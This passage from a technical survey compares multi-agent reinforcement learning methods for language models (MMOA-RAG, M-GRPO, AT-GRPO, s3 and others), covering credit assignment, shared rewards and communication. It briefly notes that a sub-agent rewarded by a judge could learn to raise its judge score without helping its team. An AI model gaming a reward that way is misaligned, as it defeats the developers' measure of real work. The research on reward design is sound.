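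A single copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, plays all three agents under different prompts. In the joint stage, multi-agent PPO trains this shared policy. At the end of its output, agent $i$ receives

$$F_1 + P_i - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{output}_i \mid \text{input}_i)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\text{output}_i \mid \text{input}_i)}$$

where $P_i$ is the agent's penalty, $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after the warm start. The last term penalises drift from that model.

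Each question is one interaction in which every agent takes one turn, in a fixed order. Training time grows in proportion to the number of agents, but joint training doesn't increase the compute needed to run the pipeline afterwards.

### Results against separately tuned pipelines

Chen and colleagues used two multi-hop datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and one of mostly single-step questions, AmbigQA. They rebuilt the competing methods on the same Llama model. The table shows F1 scores out of 100:

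| Pipeline | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no retrieval | 31.2 | 29.5 | 33.4 |
| Untrained model with retrieval | 30.7 | 22.8 | 33.6 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 44.5 | 43.4 | 44.4 |
| Generator fine-tuned to withstand irrelevant passages (RetRobust) | 46.5 | 44.5 | 44.8 |
| Rewriter trained with PPO, fine-tuned generator | 46.3 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Selector trained with PPO, fine-tuned generator | 44.5 | 43.3 | 45.8 |
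| MMOA-RAG after the warm start | 44.7 | 43.0 | 46.7 |
| MMOA-RAG after joint training | 48.3 | 46.4 | 48.6 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from supervised fine-tuning. Joint training then added 3.6 points on HotpotQA, 3.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 1.9 on AmbigQA. The gains were larger on multi-hop questions, perhaps because longer chains of steps give the parts more ways to be misaligned.

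A fairer comparison with separate tuning uses the same parts in both pipelines. When Chen and colleagues removed the selector and jointly trained only the rewriter and the generator, F1 was 47.9, 46.2 and 47.5 on the three datasets, 1.6 to 2 points higher than the pipeline with a PPO-trained rewriter and a fine-tuned generator. But that generator had no reinforcement learning, so some of the difference may come from training the generator with reinforcement learning rather than from training the two parts together. No comparison includes a pipeline whose parts were each trained separately with reinforcement learning, which would show whether joint training itself helps.

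The same experiment shows that the selector contributes little. Adding it to the jointly trained pair raised F1 by at most 0.4 points on the multi-hop datasets and by about 1 point on AmbigQA.

In another ablation, the researchers kept all three agents but excluded one at a time from joint training. Training all three together worked best on every dataset. Excluding the selector hurt performance least, probably because the generator learned to ignore unhelpful passages by itself. On AmbigQA, excluding the generator hurt performance most and slowed learning. The paper gives these results only as plots. They are also hard to interpret if the agents still shared weights, because training two agents would then also change the third.

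The training transferred fairly well to other questions. After training on HotpotQA alone, MMOA-RAG scored 45.6 on AmbigQA, while the best competing method trained the same way scored 44.1. The version of MMOA-RAG trained on AmbigQA scored 3 points higher. Both datasets draw on Wikipedia, so this is a modest test of transfer.

When Chen and colleagues tested the models they had trained with the Contriever retriever on two stronger retrievers, BGE and E5, MMOA-RAG's lead in F1 over the best alternative shrank from 1.8–2.7 points to 0.3–1.4 points. With BGE, a pipeline with only a fine-tuned generator reached 54.3 on HotpotQA, 6 points more than the full MMOA-RAG with Contriever. Changing the retriever therefore mattered more on this dataset than training the agents together.

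### The untrained retriever, the fixed order and the shared reward

Chen and colleagues left the retriever untrained because it is hard to treat as a reinforcement learning agent. Later methods train this part of the system. *Agentic-R* (2026) alternates between training a search agent and training its retriever. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) trains the retriever directly by sampling the numerical representations used to match queries with documents. *CoSearch* (2026) jointly trains the agent that reads the retrieved documents and the model that ranks them. Its average F1 over seven benchmarks was 0.568, which is 2.7% higher in relative terms than with a fixed ranker. This closed only about 27% of the gap to an ideal ranker, so retrieval remained a bottleneck.

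The second Vermont sub-question is a problem because the pipeline's steps run in a fixed order. It can't search for the conference, read its name and then search for that name's history. *PRISMA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this with placeholders. To find the capital of the country that Lyon belongs to, its planner writes one sub-question about which country that is and another about the capital of "[ANSWER_0]", which the system fills in after the first search. *JADE* (2026) goes further and lets a planner choose the steps for each question. It trains the planner together with the agents that carry out the plan, on the grounds that a sophisticated plan fails if they can't execute it.

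The shared reward also doesn't show which agent failed. In the Vermont example before joint training, all three agents would earn 0.4 for "Yankee Conference". The rewriter made the main mistake, since its output led to no passages containing the answer, and the selector could not have fixed that. Over many questions, the baseline and the variation between attempts help separate good outputs from bad ones, but the signal is noisy.

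For this reason, Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained the parts of PRISMA separately. They rewarded the planner for well-formed sub-questions and the solver for correct answers with the right citations, then froze both and trained an inspector to find errors in their outputs. Freezing them keeps the inspector's training examples from changing, but it also prevents the planner and solver from adapting to the inspector, as with the generators in MADA-RL.

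Separate rewards also need more supervision. PRISMA uses a judge for the plans, labelled supporting documents for the citations and a stronger model's verdicts for the inspector, whereas MMOA-RAG's joint stage needs only the known answers. PRISMA gave exactly the right answer on 50.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 36.2% for MMOA-RAG. But it used a newer model, a different retriever and repeated searches, so the comparison doesn't show whether separate training is better.

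### Search agents that delegate: M-GRPO

In 2025, reinforcement learning became a common way to train models to decide when to search, what to search for and when to stop. Search-R1, by Jin and colleagues, is a well-known single-model example. For harder questions that may need dozens of web pages, developers built hierarchies in which one agent plans the research and others carry out parts of it. Li, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) that training a whole hierarchy was still impractical, so most researchers trained only the planner.

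Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained a main agent and a sub-agent with M-GRPO. The main agent plans the research, hands out subtasks and writes the final answer. The sub-agent searches the web, reads pages and reports back. The main agent decides how often to call the sub-agent and what to ask, so it can use one report to write the next request. Both agents start from Qwen3-30B-A3B but have separate weights.

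The main agent's reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for a valid format. An invalid format earns either agent nothing. For a validly formatted report, the sub-agent's reward is

$$R_{\text{sub}} = 0.1 + 0.4\,r_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{judge}}$$

where $r_{\text{answer}}$ is the main agent's score for correctness and $r_{\text{judge}}$ is a language model's rating of how well the sub-agent did its subtask. The rating is meant to give a good report some credit even if the main agent then fails.

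It only partly succeeds, because a poor report can still earn more than a good one. If the judge rates a good report 0.8 out of 1 but the final answer is wrong, the sub-agent gets 0.1 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.5. If the judge rates a poor report 0.2 but the final answer is right, the sub-agent gets 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6. Hong and colleagues chose the weights as a compromise, because relying only on the judge could train the sub-agent to raise its judge score without helping the main agent.

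GRPO also needs a change because the number of sub-agent calls varies between attempts. The main agent makes eight attempts at each question, and M-GRPO adjusts each attempt to eight sub-agent reports, copying reports at random if there are too few and dropping some if there are too many. The baseline for the sub-agent is the average reward of all 64 reports. This gives each attempt equal weight, but it compares reports on different subtasks, so a good report on a hard subtask can look worse than an average report on an easy one.

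In one example of what the main agent learned, the task was to find the zip codes where a fish made popular by the film *Finding Nemo* had appeared as a non-native species. Before training, the main agent's request left out that pet owners had released the fish, and the final answer was wrong. After training, the request included this detail and the answer was correct.

Training both the main agent and the sub-agent gave better results on three web research benchmarks than training only the main agent. A single agent with the sub-agent's tools earned the lowest reward during training. Hong and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't give final scores in the text. The two-agent system trained on 64 GPUs and the single agent on 32, so comparing them doesn't separate the benefit of two agents from that of more computation.

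A later experiment shows that training a hierarchy of agents on a shared reward can lower its accuracy. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained a main agent and its sub-agents with a shared policy and tested them on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Accuracy was 72.5% after supervised fine-tuning. It fell to 71.0% when every agent received the same advantage, and to 70.4% when only the main agent learned.

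The paper's own method has a judge label each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report can't receive a negative advantage, and a harmful one can't receive a positive advantage. This raised accuracy to 73.5% and shortened the longest chain of steps by 24.5% compared with shared credit. The gain over the supervised model is only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

### Is one model enough?

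A fixed pipeline such as MMOA-RAG no longer has a clear accuracy advantage over a single model trained to search, such as Search-R1. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the two, and published scores can't replace a direct comparison. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) found that Search-R1's average score changes by several points depending on the version of Wikipedia used. The pipeline's remaining advantage is mainly practical, because it searches in one round and its compute use is easy to predict.

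The evidence is better for training an extra module alongside a search agent. CoSearch averages an F1 of 0.568, compared with 0.533 for Search-R1, although part of this gain comes simply from having a ranker. Some developers still train search as a separate skill. *T-Search* (2026) describes a model that only searches and returns a ranked set of evidence, which another model can use to answer.

The main theoretical argument for a single model is that messages lose information. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that one agent could read, and $M$ a message computed from $C$. Then $M$ can't contain more information about the answer than $C$ does:

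$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested this with untrained teams that answered from memory. When a single agent and a team had the same token budget for reasoning, the single agent did as well or better, except when the budget was too small for useful reasoning.

The argument depends on a model making full use of whatever it reads, and Tran and Kiela note that a team can do better when the context is long or noisy. Web research produces this kind of context. A sub-agent can read many pages and return a short report, while a single agent has to keep its search results in its context or compress them itself.

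Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation only after training. Before training, their model scored 59.0% on BrowseComp by itself and 58.0% with sub-agents. After training, it scored 66.5% by itself and 73.5% with sub-agents, under the same budget. That 7-point difference is the clearest evidence here that a team can outperform one model at search. The comparison still somewhat favours the team, because the model was trained to delegate and then tested without sub-agents. A stricter test would train a second model to search alone with the same amount of computation.

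## Teams with one shared reward: MAGRPO, AT-GRPO and s3

When a team earns one reward, the training algorithm has to decide which team members should learn from it. A search team may succeed because of one good report even though three others were useless. PRISMA avoids this problem by rewarding each part separately, which requires extra labels and judges. Other methods keep a team reward and change what they compare it with.

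### MAGRPO compares whole teams

The simplest approach is to give every agent the same credit. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with MAGRPO, a multi-agent version of GRPO. The agents attempt the same task together $G$ times. If $r_\tau^{(g)}$ is the team's reward on turn $\tau$ of attempt $g$, and the turns run from 0 to $H-1$, the advantage on turn $t$ is

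$$A_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R_t^{(k)}, \qquad R_t^{(g)} = \sum_{\tau=t}^{H-1} r_\tau^{(g)}$$

The agents have separate weights, but the algorithm applies the same advantage to all their outputs on that turn.

As with the code reviewers, an agent that does good work can therefore lose credit because a teammate made a mistake. Averaging over many attempts reduces this problem, but it works less well in larger teams, where each agent accounts for less of the variation in reward.

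Liu and colleagues tested MAGRPO on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B that couldn't see each other's code. One wrote a helper function, and the other wrote the main function that should call it. The reward rose in levels, for defining both functions, writing valid Python, passing tests and having the main function use the helper. The table shows the share of tests passed on HumanEval and on CoopHumanEval, a set of problems chosen because they divide naturally into parts:

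| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B model, trained alone | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Two 3B models, untrained | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4% | 75.0% |

Having two agents write one function without communicating hurts performance a lot, and much of the gain from training comes from recovering that loss. With one turn, the pair beat the single model only on the problems chosen for teamwork. With several turns, the pair received error reports on its code, but the single model did not.

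In a second experiment, two 1.7-billion-parameter models each wrote a summary of the same post, one short and one detailed. Training raised the pair's score from 23.2% to 94.5% of the maximum. But the score measured only the summaries' lengths, their shared vocabulary and their use of transition words, so a high score is only weak evidence that the summaries were good.

### Why different histories need different baselines

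MAGRPO's baseline becomes less suitable after the first turn. Suppose a reader comments on a code change and an editor then revises the code. In two of four attempts, the reader's comment identifies the bug, and in the other two it is misleading. The editor's reward is the share of tests that the revised code passes:

| Reader's comment | Tests passed | Advantage, common baseline (0.5) | Advantage, separate baselines (0.8 and 0.2) |
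|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the bug | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Identifies the bug | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Misleading | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Misleading | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

With the common baseline, the editor gets credit or blame for the reader's work. The update reinforces even the worse of the two revisions that followed a good comment and suppresses even the better of the two that followed a bad one. Separate baselines avoid this by comparing only revisions that started from the same situation.

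A common baseline mostly adds noise, though *STRONGER-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect as bias. Sharing a baseline between the two seats in SPIRAL's games also mostly added noise, which was enough to ruin training.

Their method, AT-GRPO, compares outputs only if they come from the same agent on the same turn of the same attempt. This creates a practical problem. If the algorithm samples four complete conversations, each has a different history by the second turn, so every output is alone in its group and there is nothing to compare it with. AT-GRPO therefore branches at every turn:

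1. The agent whose turn it is writes four candidate outputs from the same prompt.
2. The algorithm scores all four and computes their advantages within that group.
3. The highest-scoring candidate joins the history, and the next agent continues from there.

The reward isn't purely shared. For agent $i$ on turn $t$, it is

$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{team}} + r_{t,i}^{\text{loc}}$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 in the experiments and the second term scores the agent's own job. When a coder and a tester work together, for example, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The tester also earns a reward if a reference solution passes its tests.

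Because AT-GRPO scores each candidate immediately, it can undervalue an output that helps only later. Zhao and colleagues assume that a candidate with a higher immediate reward never has a lower chance of final success. This assumption can fail in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, because pushing one box into place can block the way for another. Training also continues from the best of four candidates at each turn, whereas at run time the agents continue from whatever they write.

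### What AT-GRPO achieved

The table shows results with Qwen3-8B, using separate weights for each role. Plan-Path asks for a route through a 10×10 grid with obstacles.

| System | Sokoban | Plan-Path | Sudoku | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 9.0% | 12.0% | 48.0% | 22.8% | 15.8% | 18.3% |
| Single agent, GRPO | 14.0% | 47.0% | 54.0% | 25.7% | 12.1% | 18.3% |
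| Team, untrained | 16.0% | 71.0% | 72.0% | 28.0% | 17.6% | 36.6% |
| Team, ordinary GRPO | 30.0% | 96.0% | 99.0% | 24.2% | 10.3% | 33.3% |
| Team, AT-GRPO | 98.0% | 96.0% | 99.0% | 33.1% | 18.1% | 57.0% |

Zhao and colleagues summarise the planning results as a rise from 14.0–47.0% with single-agent training to 96.0–99.5% with the team. The single-agent range leaves out Sudoku, and the team range includes a score from a version with shared weights.

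This comparison favours the team because the single agent has to choose its moves without a program. In the team, one agent writes Python programs, such as a search for the shortest path, and the other checks the output and chooses the moves. On Plan-Path, the untrained team scored 24 points more than the trained single agent, so being able to run code accounts for much of the difference.

The new grouping was needed only on some tasks. Ordinary GRPO did equally well on Plan-Path and Sudoku, but reached only 30% on Sokoban and made the team worse at programming. AT-GRPO needs a capable model. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 97% of the Plan-Path problems but only 11.5% of the Sokoban ones.

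Training still succeeds without detailed hints in the reward. The original reward for Plan-Path gave the planner credit for each move on a shortest path. When the researchers rewarded only final success and valid formatting, the version with shared weights still scored 89% on Plan-Path, down from 93%, and 93% on Sokoban, down from 96%.

An ablation with the 1.7B model provides a comparison missing from the MAPoRL and MMOA-RAG experiments. Zhao and colleagues trained the two Plan-Path agents separately. These agents solved 11.0% and 14.5% of the problems alone and 16% as a team. Agents trained together solved 96%, but only 6% after the researchers swapped their weights. Joint training clearly mattered, but the experiment doesn't show that both agents had to learn at once. The separately trained agents had never practised the workflow, and training one agent with a frozen partner might have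 recovered some of the difference.

The gains were smaller in programming and mathematics. The team outscored the trained single agent by an average of 3.87 points in programming with the 1.7B model and 7.62 with the 8B model, and by 9.0 to 17.93 points in mathematics. Training improved the 8B team by only 5.1, 2.1 and 0.5 points on the three programming benchmarks. Its large gain on the 2024 AIME is about six more problems out of 30, while its score on OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems, rose only from 56.5% to 56.6%.

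### Unequal rewards and marginal contributions

Agents that share a reward can still have different average rewards if some of them act only in certain attempts. Suppose a coder writes 100 programs, of which 80 pass the tests. A repairer works on the other 20 and fixes two. The coder's outputs have an average reward of 0.82 and the repairer's 0.1. If the algorithm pools all 120 outputs, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.46. Each failed repair gets an advantage of −1.53, so training suppresses nearly everything the repairer writes, including sensible attempts to fix hopeless programs.

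Pooling can also make training unstable. If agent $k$'s rewards have mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and the pooled rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared advantage of that agent's outputs is

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

This value is 2.1 for the repairer and 0.8 for the coder. An agent with a high value tends to receive large, erratic updates. Dr. MAS, a method from 2026, normalizes each agent's rewards with that agent's own mean and standard deviation, which makes the value 1 for both. A failed repair then gets −0.33 and a successful one +3. Dr. MAS extends SPIRAL's baseline for each seat by also adjusting the scale. M-GRPO likewise keeps a separate baseline for its sub-agent.

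Normalizing by agent doesn't measure whether a particular output helped. SHARP, another method from 2026, bases part of an agent's reward on its *marginal contribution*, meaning how much better the team does with that agent than without it. Suppose a planner alone answers 40% of questions, a searcher alone answers none, and together they answer 80%. The searcher's marginal contribution is then 40 percentage points and the planner's is 80, which add up to 120, more than the team's 80%.

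The Shapley value, a game-theory idea that SHARP draws on, corrects this by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. The planner adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, so its share is 0.6. The searcher adds 0 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its share is 0.2, and the two shares add up to 0.8. An exact calculation needs a result for every subset of the team. Four agents have 16 subsets and sixteen agents have 65,536, so large teams need an approximation.

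### How s3 trains a team without roles

*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trains a team of identical agents and lets it work out how to organise itself, without estimating each agent's contribution. The agents share one policy, and no agent has a role, leads the others or waits for its turn. Each works on its own copy of the task and can message one teammate or all of them. An agent gets a notification when a message arrives and decides whether to read it. Agents never see each other's reasoning.

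Each problem is one interaction. The agents get new names and empty inboxes for each one, so they can't develop habits towards a particular teammate. The team is modeled as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which sending a message is a possible action.

A team succeeds if at least one agent reaches the correct answer. Its reward depends on success and on $c$, the share of the team's token allowance that it used:

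$$R = S\,(1 - \lambda c), \qquad c = \min\left(\frac{n_1 + \dots + n_N}{N L},\; 1\right)$$

Here $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $n_i$ is the number of tokens agent $i$ wrote, $N$ is the number of agents and $L$ is each agent's token limit. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.25. A successful team that writes a quarter of its allowed tokens receives 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.94, and one that writes all of them receives 0.75. A failed team receives 0 however few tokens it writes, so it gains nothing by giving up early.

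Eight teams attempt each problem independently. Every token written by any member of team $g$ receives the advantage

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As in MAGRPO, a useful message and a useless one from the same attempt get equal credit. Unlike AT-GRPO, this method compares complete attempts that all started from the same problem, so differing histories aren't an issue. A message can also get credit for a success that comes much later.

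The token penalty matters most once a team performs well. If all eight teams succeed, four with rewards of 0.95 and four with 0.93, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the advantages are +1 and −1. A difference of 0.02 then has as much influence as the difference between success and failure had earlier in training.

### Sharing numbers

In the first task, each of four agents receives a private number from 1 to 99, written as a word. The team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. The sorting is easy, but no agent can do it without learning the others' numbers.

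Jha and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for 200 updates and tested it six times on each of 32 new problems. The team succeeded 1.6% of the time before training and 93% after training with the shared reward. A team that learned by imitating its own successful attempts reached 35%, probably in part because it also copied the unnecessary messages in them. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, the team reached 13%.

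At first, about half of the teams included an agent that never sent its number. Most of the other teams exchanged numbers in direct messages, but some broadcast them to everyone. Teams in which each agent broadcast its number exactly once had a success rate about 30 percentage points higher than teams using direct messages on the same problem. Training favoured this pattern, and by the end about 80% of teams followed it. The typical length of an agent's first stretch of reasoning also fell from at least 700 words to 65, so agents sent their number before any notification could interrupt them.

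The prompt includes an example broadcast in which an agent shares the number forty-two, so the agents didn't invent the broadcast entirely on their own. When agents misreported their own number, they gave "forty-two" a quarter of the time. Late in training, most failures came from agents that had received all the numbers but copied one wrongly.

### Why agents with individual rewards stop sharing

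With individual rewards, an agent gains nothing by sending its number, because the number is useful only to its teammates. Every agent would do better if all shared, but each does at least as well by waiting for the others. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game, in which people benefit from a common fund whether or not they pay into it. During training, more agents read their messages before sending anything, and many never sent their number.

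The algorithm makes this worse by normalizing each agent's reward over all 32 agents that attempt the problem, including its teammates. An agent whose message helps a teammate succeed therefore raises the average that its own reward is compared with.

Late in training, silent agents were correct 5.6% of the time and the others 1.8%, but teams with a silent agent succeeded less often. The task itself explains part of the difference between agents, because when exactly one agent stays silent, only that agent can receive all four numbers, and its teammates can succeed only by guessing.

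Many of the agents that never sent a message seem to have been distracted; their silence wasn't a deliberate strategy. The silent agents mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of their reasoning steps, and in 47% of the steps they planned to send their number. Near the end of training, 54% of the agents whose first turn was interrupted by a notification never sent their number, compared with 16% of the others. The interrupted agents turned to their inbox and didn't return to the plan. Training corrected this habit with the team reward, because forgetting lowered the whole team's reward, but not with individual rewards, because the agent that forgot lost nothing.

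Since nothing carries over between problems, teammates also couldn't respond to an agent's silence by withholding their own numbers the next time.

### Searching a tree, compared with independent attempts

A team of several agents can look effective simply because it makes more attempts. The standard comparison is best-of-N, in which $N$ agents work independently and the group succeeds if any of them does. If each agent succeeds with probability $p$, the group succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^N$. With $p$ at 0.4, this is 87% for four agents and 98% for eight. The number-sharing task doesn't allow this comparison, because no agent can solve it alone.

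In the second task, the agents look for an exit in a tree of 391 rooms. Each junction has three doors leading deeper, and 27 rooms are possible exits. The shortest route takes 30 moves. A full search can take up to 780, which is usually more than a single agent can make within its token limit. All agents see the doors in the same order, so agents with similar habits tend to search the same branch.

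Jha and colleagues matched the training of teams and solo agents closely. Both used Qwen3-1.7B and first imitated scripted searches of the same smaller trees, though only the team's scripts included messages. In each update, both worked on the same 16 problems and produced 512 individual attempts, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per agent. At test time, the independent agents had the same limit as team members.

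With four agents, the team found the exit in 89.6% of attempts, compared with 80.2% for best-of-four. The table shows the difference for other numbers of agents, using the same trained models:

| Number of agents | Team's lead over best-of-N (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | +4.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 | +9.4 | 3.1 |
| 6 | +7.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | +0.5 | 1.9 |
| 12 | −1.6 | 0.7 |
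| 16 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 9.4-point lead is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the 7.3-point lead with six agents is. With eight agents the lead disappears, because independent search also succeeds almost every time. Communication helps in this task by reducing the number of agents needed. Four communicating agents did nearly as well as six independent ones, and six did nearly as well as eight.

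Reinforcement learning produced only part of this lead. After imitation alone, the team was 3.1 points ahead, at 84.9% against 81.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised the team's success rate by 4.7 points and lowered the solo result by 1.6 points, a drop within the noise. Without the scripted demonstrations, the team reached only 13.5% and best-of-four only 15.1%.

The agents' organisation in this task also came largely from the scripts. An agent announced each branch before entering it and, after searching it, reported that there was no exit. The scripted explorers had used both kinds of message, and the wording hardly changed during training. The number-sharing task gives better evidence that a team can develop its own way of communicating.

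The ablation without messages probably overstates the value of communication. Disabling messaging lowered success by 19 points, but those agents had first learned from demonstrations with messages. They did about 10 points worse than the solo-trained agents, which also had no messages but spread out more evenly over the first three doors. The messaging agents' lead over the solo-trained agents is therefore a better estimate of the benefit.

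Even that baseline could be stronger, because solo training rewards each agent for its own success and so gives the copies no reason to search different branches. An algorithm could instead reward all the independent agents when any one of them succeeds. The ablation used this kind of reward, but only on agents trained to expect messages.

The shared reward wasn't necessary in the tree search. Communicating agents with individual rewards succeeded 90.6% of the time, about the same as with the team reward. Any agent can find the exit, so a teammate's report directly helps the agent that reads it. The sender gains nothing from its report under individual rewards, but the agents had already learned from the scripts to send reports.

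Messages could also mislead, because agents sometimes reported a branch as empty after seeing only part of it. When an agent making such a report had seen no more than half of the branch, the exit was there 13% of the time. Teams in which someone read a false report about the branch with the exit succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams.

Few other experiments control for computation this carefully. *STRONGER-MAS* did not compare its team with best-of-N sampling, and the team produced more training data per update than the single agent. Avalon-M1 trains a manager agent that hires and directs specialists. Jha and colleagues report that a single agent allowed to think for longer achieved about three fifths of that system's gain when both used the same number of tokens.

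Communication can help without joint training. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave untrained teams a shared directory for exchanging findings. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of $k$ agents solved as many tasks as $4k$ independent agents, and its advantage grew with $k$. In the tree search, the advantage disappeared as the team grew, probably because ARC-AGI-3 was much harder for the agents, so independent attempts there still often failed. Park and colleagues also found that independent agents may do better when computation is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

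### Larger teams, and the limits of the evidence

Adding agents makes the number-sharing task harder. If an agent receives and correctly records each message with probability $q$, it collects all the numbers in a team of $N$ with probability $q^{N-1}$. When $q$ is 0.9, this probability is 73% in a team of four but 21% in a team of sixteen. The team has several chances because any agent can submit the list, but $q$ still has to increase as the team grows.

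The teams had trained with only four agents. With eight, the s3 team succeeded about 55% of the time and the imitation-trained team about 2%. With twelve, the s3 team was still 17.7 points ahead, but with sixteen all the methods did badly. The rule of broadcasting once and waiting for everyone therefore still worked in moderately larger teams.

Jha and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks and trained each version only once. The error bars come from six repetitions of the test, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. This limitation matters little for the 80-point gap between team and individual rewards, but much more for the lead of 7 to 9 points over best-of-N.

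Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (November 2026) gives instructions for reproducing the number-sharing experiment in about five hours on two H200 processors, for roughly $50. According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary, average success rose from 6.6% in the first five updates of a 75-update run to 82.3% in the last five. The trained team solved 26 of 32 new problems (81%) using about 8,000 tokens per attempt, while the untrained team solved 37.5% with eight attempts and about 103,000 tokens per problem. A second run, with Hugging Face's TRL training library, reached 60.9% on new problems after 50 updates.

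These runs support the finding that a team reward can teach a small model to share information. They did not include the tree search, so they don't test whether communicating agents do better than independent ones with the same amount of training.

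## What the methods share, and what training on one interaction leaves out

The s3 teams start each problem with new names and empty inboxes. Other methods clear the agents' contexts in a similar way, although the agents and tasks are very different. The table compares five of them.

| | MAPoRL | CURE | SPIRAL | MMOA-RAG | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents** | Usually two, discussing one question | A coder and a tester | Two opponents in a game | Query rewriter, selector, answer generator | Four identical teammates |
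| **Weights** | Separate adapter for each agent and turn | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| **Source of reward** | Trained verifier, plus bonuses for correcting and persuading | Trusted tests, and the results of running programs on generated tests | Rules of the game | Word overlap with the known answer, minus penalties | Success of any one agent, reduced by token use |
| **Credit rule** | An answer gets credit for its own score and for later answers | Programs compete with programs, and tests with tests | All of a player's text gets the result, minus that seat's average | Every agent gets the same score, plus its own penalty | The whole team gets the same credit, relative to other teams |
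| **Training partners** | The other agent in the run | The same model in the other role | A current copy of the model | The same model in the other roles | Copies of the model |
| **Fixed in advance** | Discussion format, verifier | Trusted tests, both roles | Games and seats | Order of steps, retriever | Team size, messaging tools |
| **Reset each time** | Question and discussion | Problem, programs and tests | Game and its history | Question, queries and passages | Task, names and inboxes |

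All five methods follow the same basic procedure. The developer sets up an encounter with a definite end. A program or a trained model scores the outcome, and the algorithm compares each score with a baseline to decide which outputs to make more likely. The agents then start a new encounter with updated weights and no record of the last one.

The most important difference is how the agents' interests relate. In SPIRAL, one player's gain is the other's loss. In MMOA-RAG and s3, the agents succeed or fail together. MAPoRL's agents have separate rewards, but these tend to rise together because each agent benefits when the others' later answers improve. CURE's coder and tester hardly interact, since neither reads what the other wrote.

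The methods also need different amounts of prepared data. MMOA-RAG needs known answers, CURE needs trusted tests, and MAPoRL needs labelled solutions to train its verifier. In SPIRAL and s3, a program can generate a new game or puzzle and score it.

### How widely the pattern holds

Most other methods also define the interaction in advance. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier co-training as limited to fixed structures, such as a discussion among agents with the same role or a workflow designed once for each kind of task.

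*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 84 works, including 42 reinforcement learning methods. Of the 48 works with an identifiable unit of credit, 23 assign credit to agents, 10 to roles, 8 to an orchestrator that hands out the work, 5 to turns and 2 to messages. All of these units fit inside one run of a system. The survey doesn't classify methods by what they reset, so it supports the pattern only indirectly. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* also supports it only indirectly, because it contrasts older and newer training by the number of steps in an episode.

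Not every method uses partners that learn in the same run. According to Zhang, the most common arrangement in practice is to train only the orchestrator and freeze the agents that work for it. He and colleagues also trained players of social games against a frozen Gemma model.

Some systems do carry information from one task to the next:

- Guo and colleagues let a model write a new workflow for each task, using a shared pool of agents, tools and skills. Letting the pool grow on demand raised accuracy by 4.83 percentage points, and adding components distilled from successful past runs raised it by another 1.44. The training reward still scores one workflow on one task.
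- *WorkflowOps* (2026) calls existing systems "memoryless" and guides new workflows with a table of past handoffs between agents. It doesn't train any model's weights.
- Code-A1's Mistake Book lets the coder's earlier failures affect later rewards, but neither agent can read it.

SPIRAL's version of Kuhn Poker is a borderline case, because the several hands of one game resemble a short series.

### The objective for one interaction and for a series

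Single-interaction training tries to maximize an agent's expected reward from one encounter. For agent $i$, the objective is

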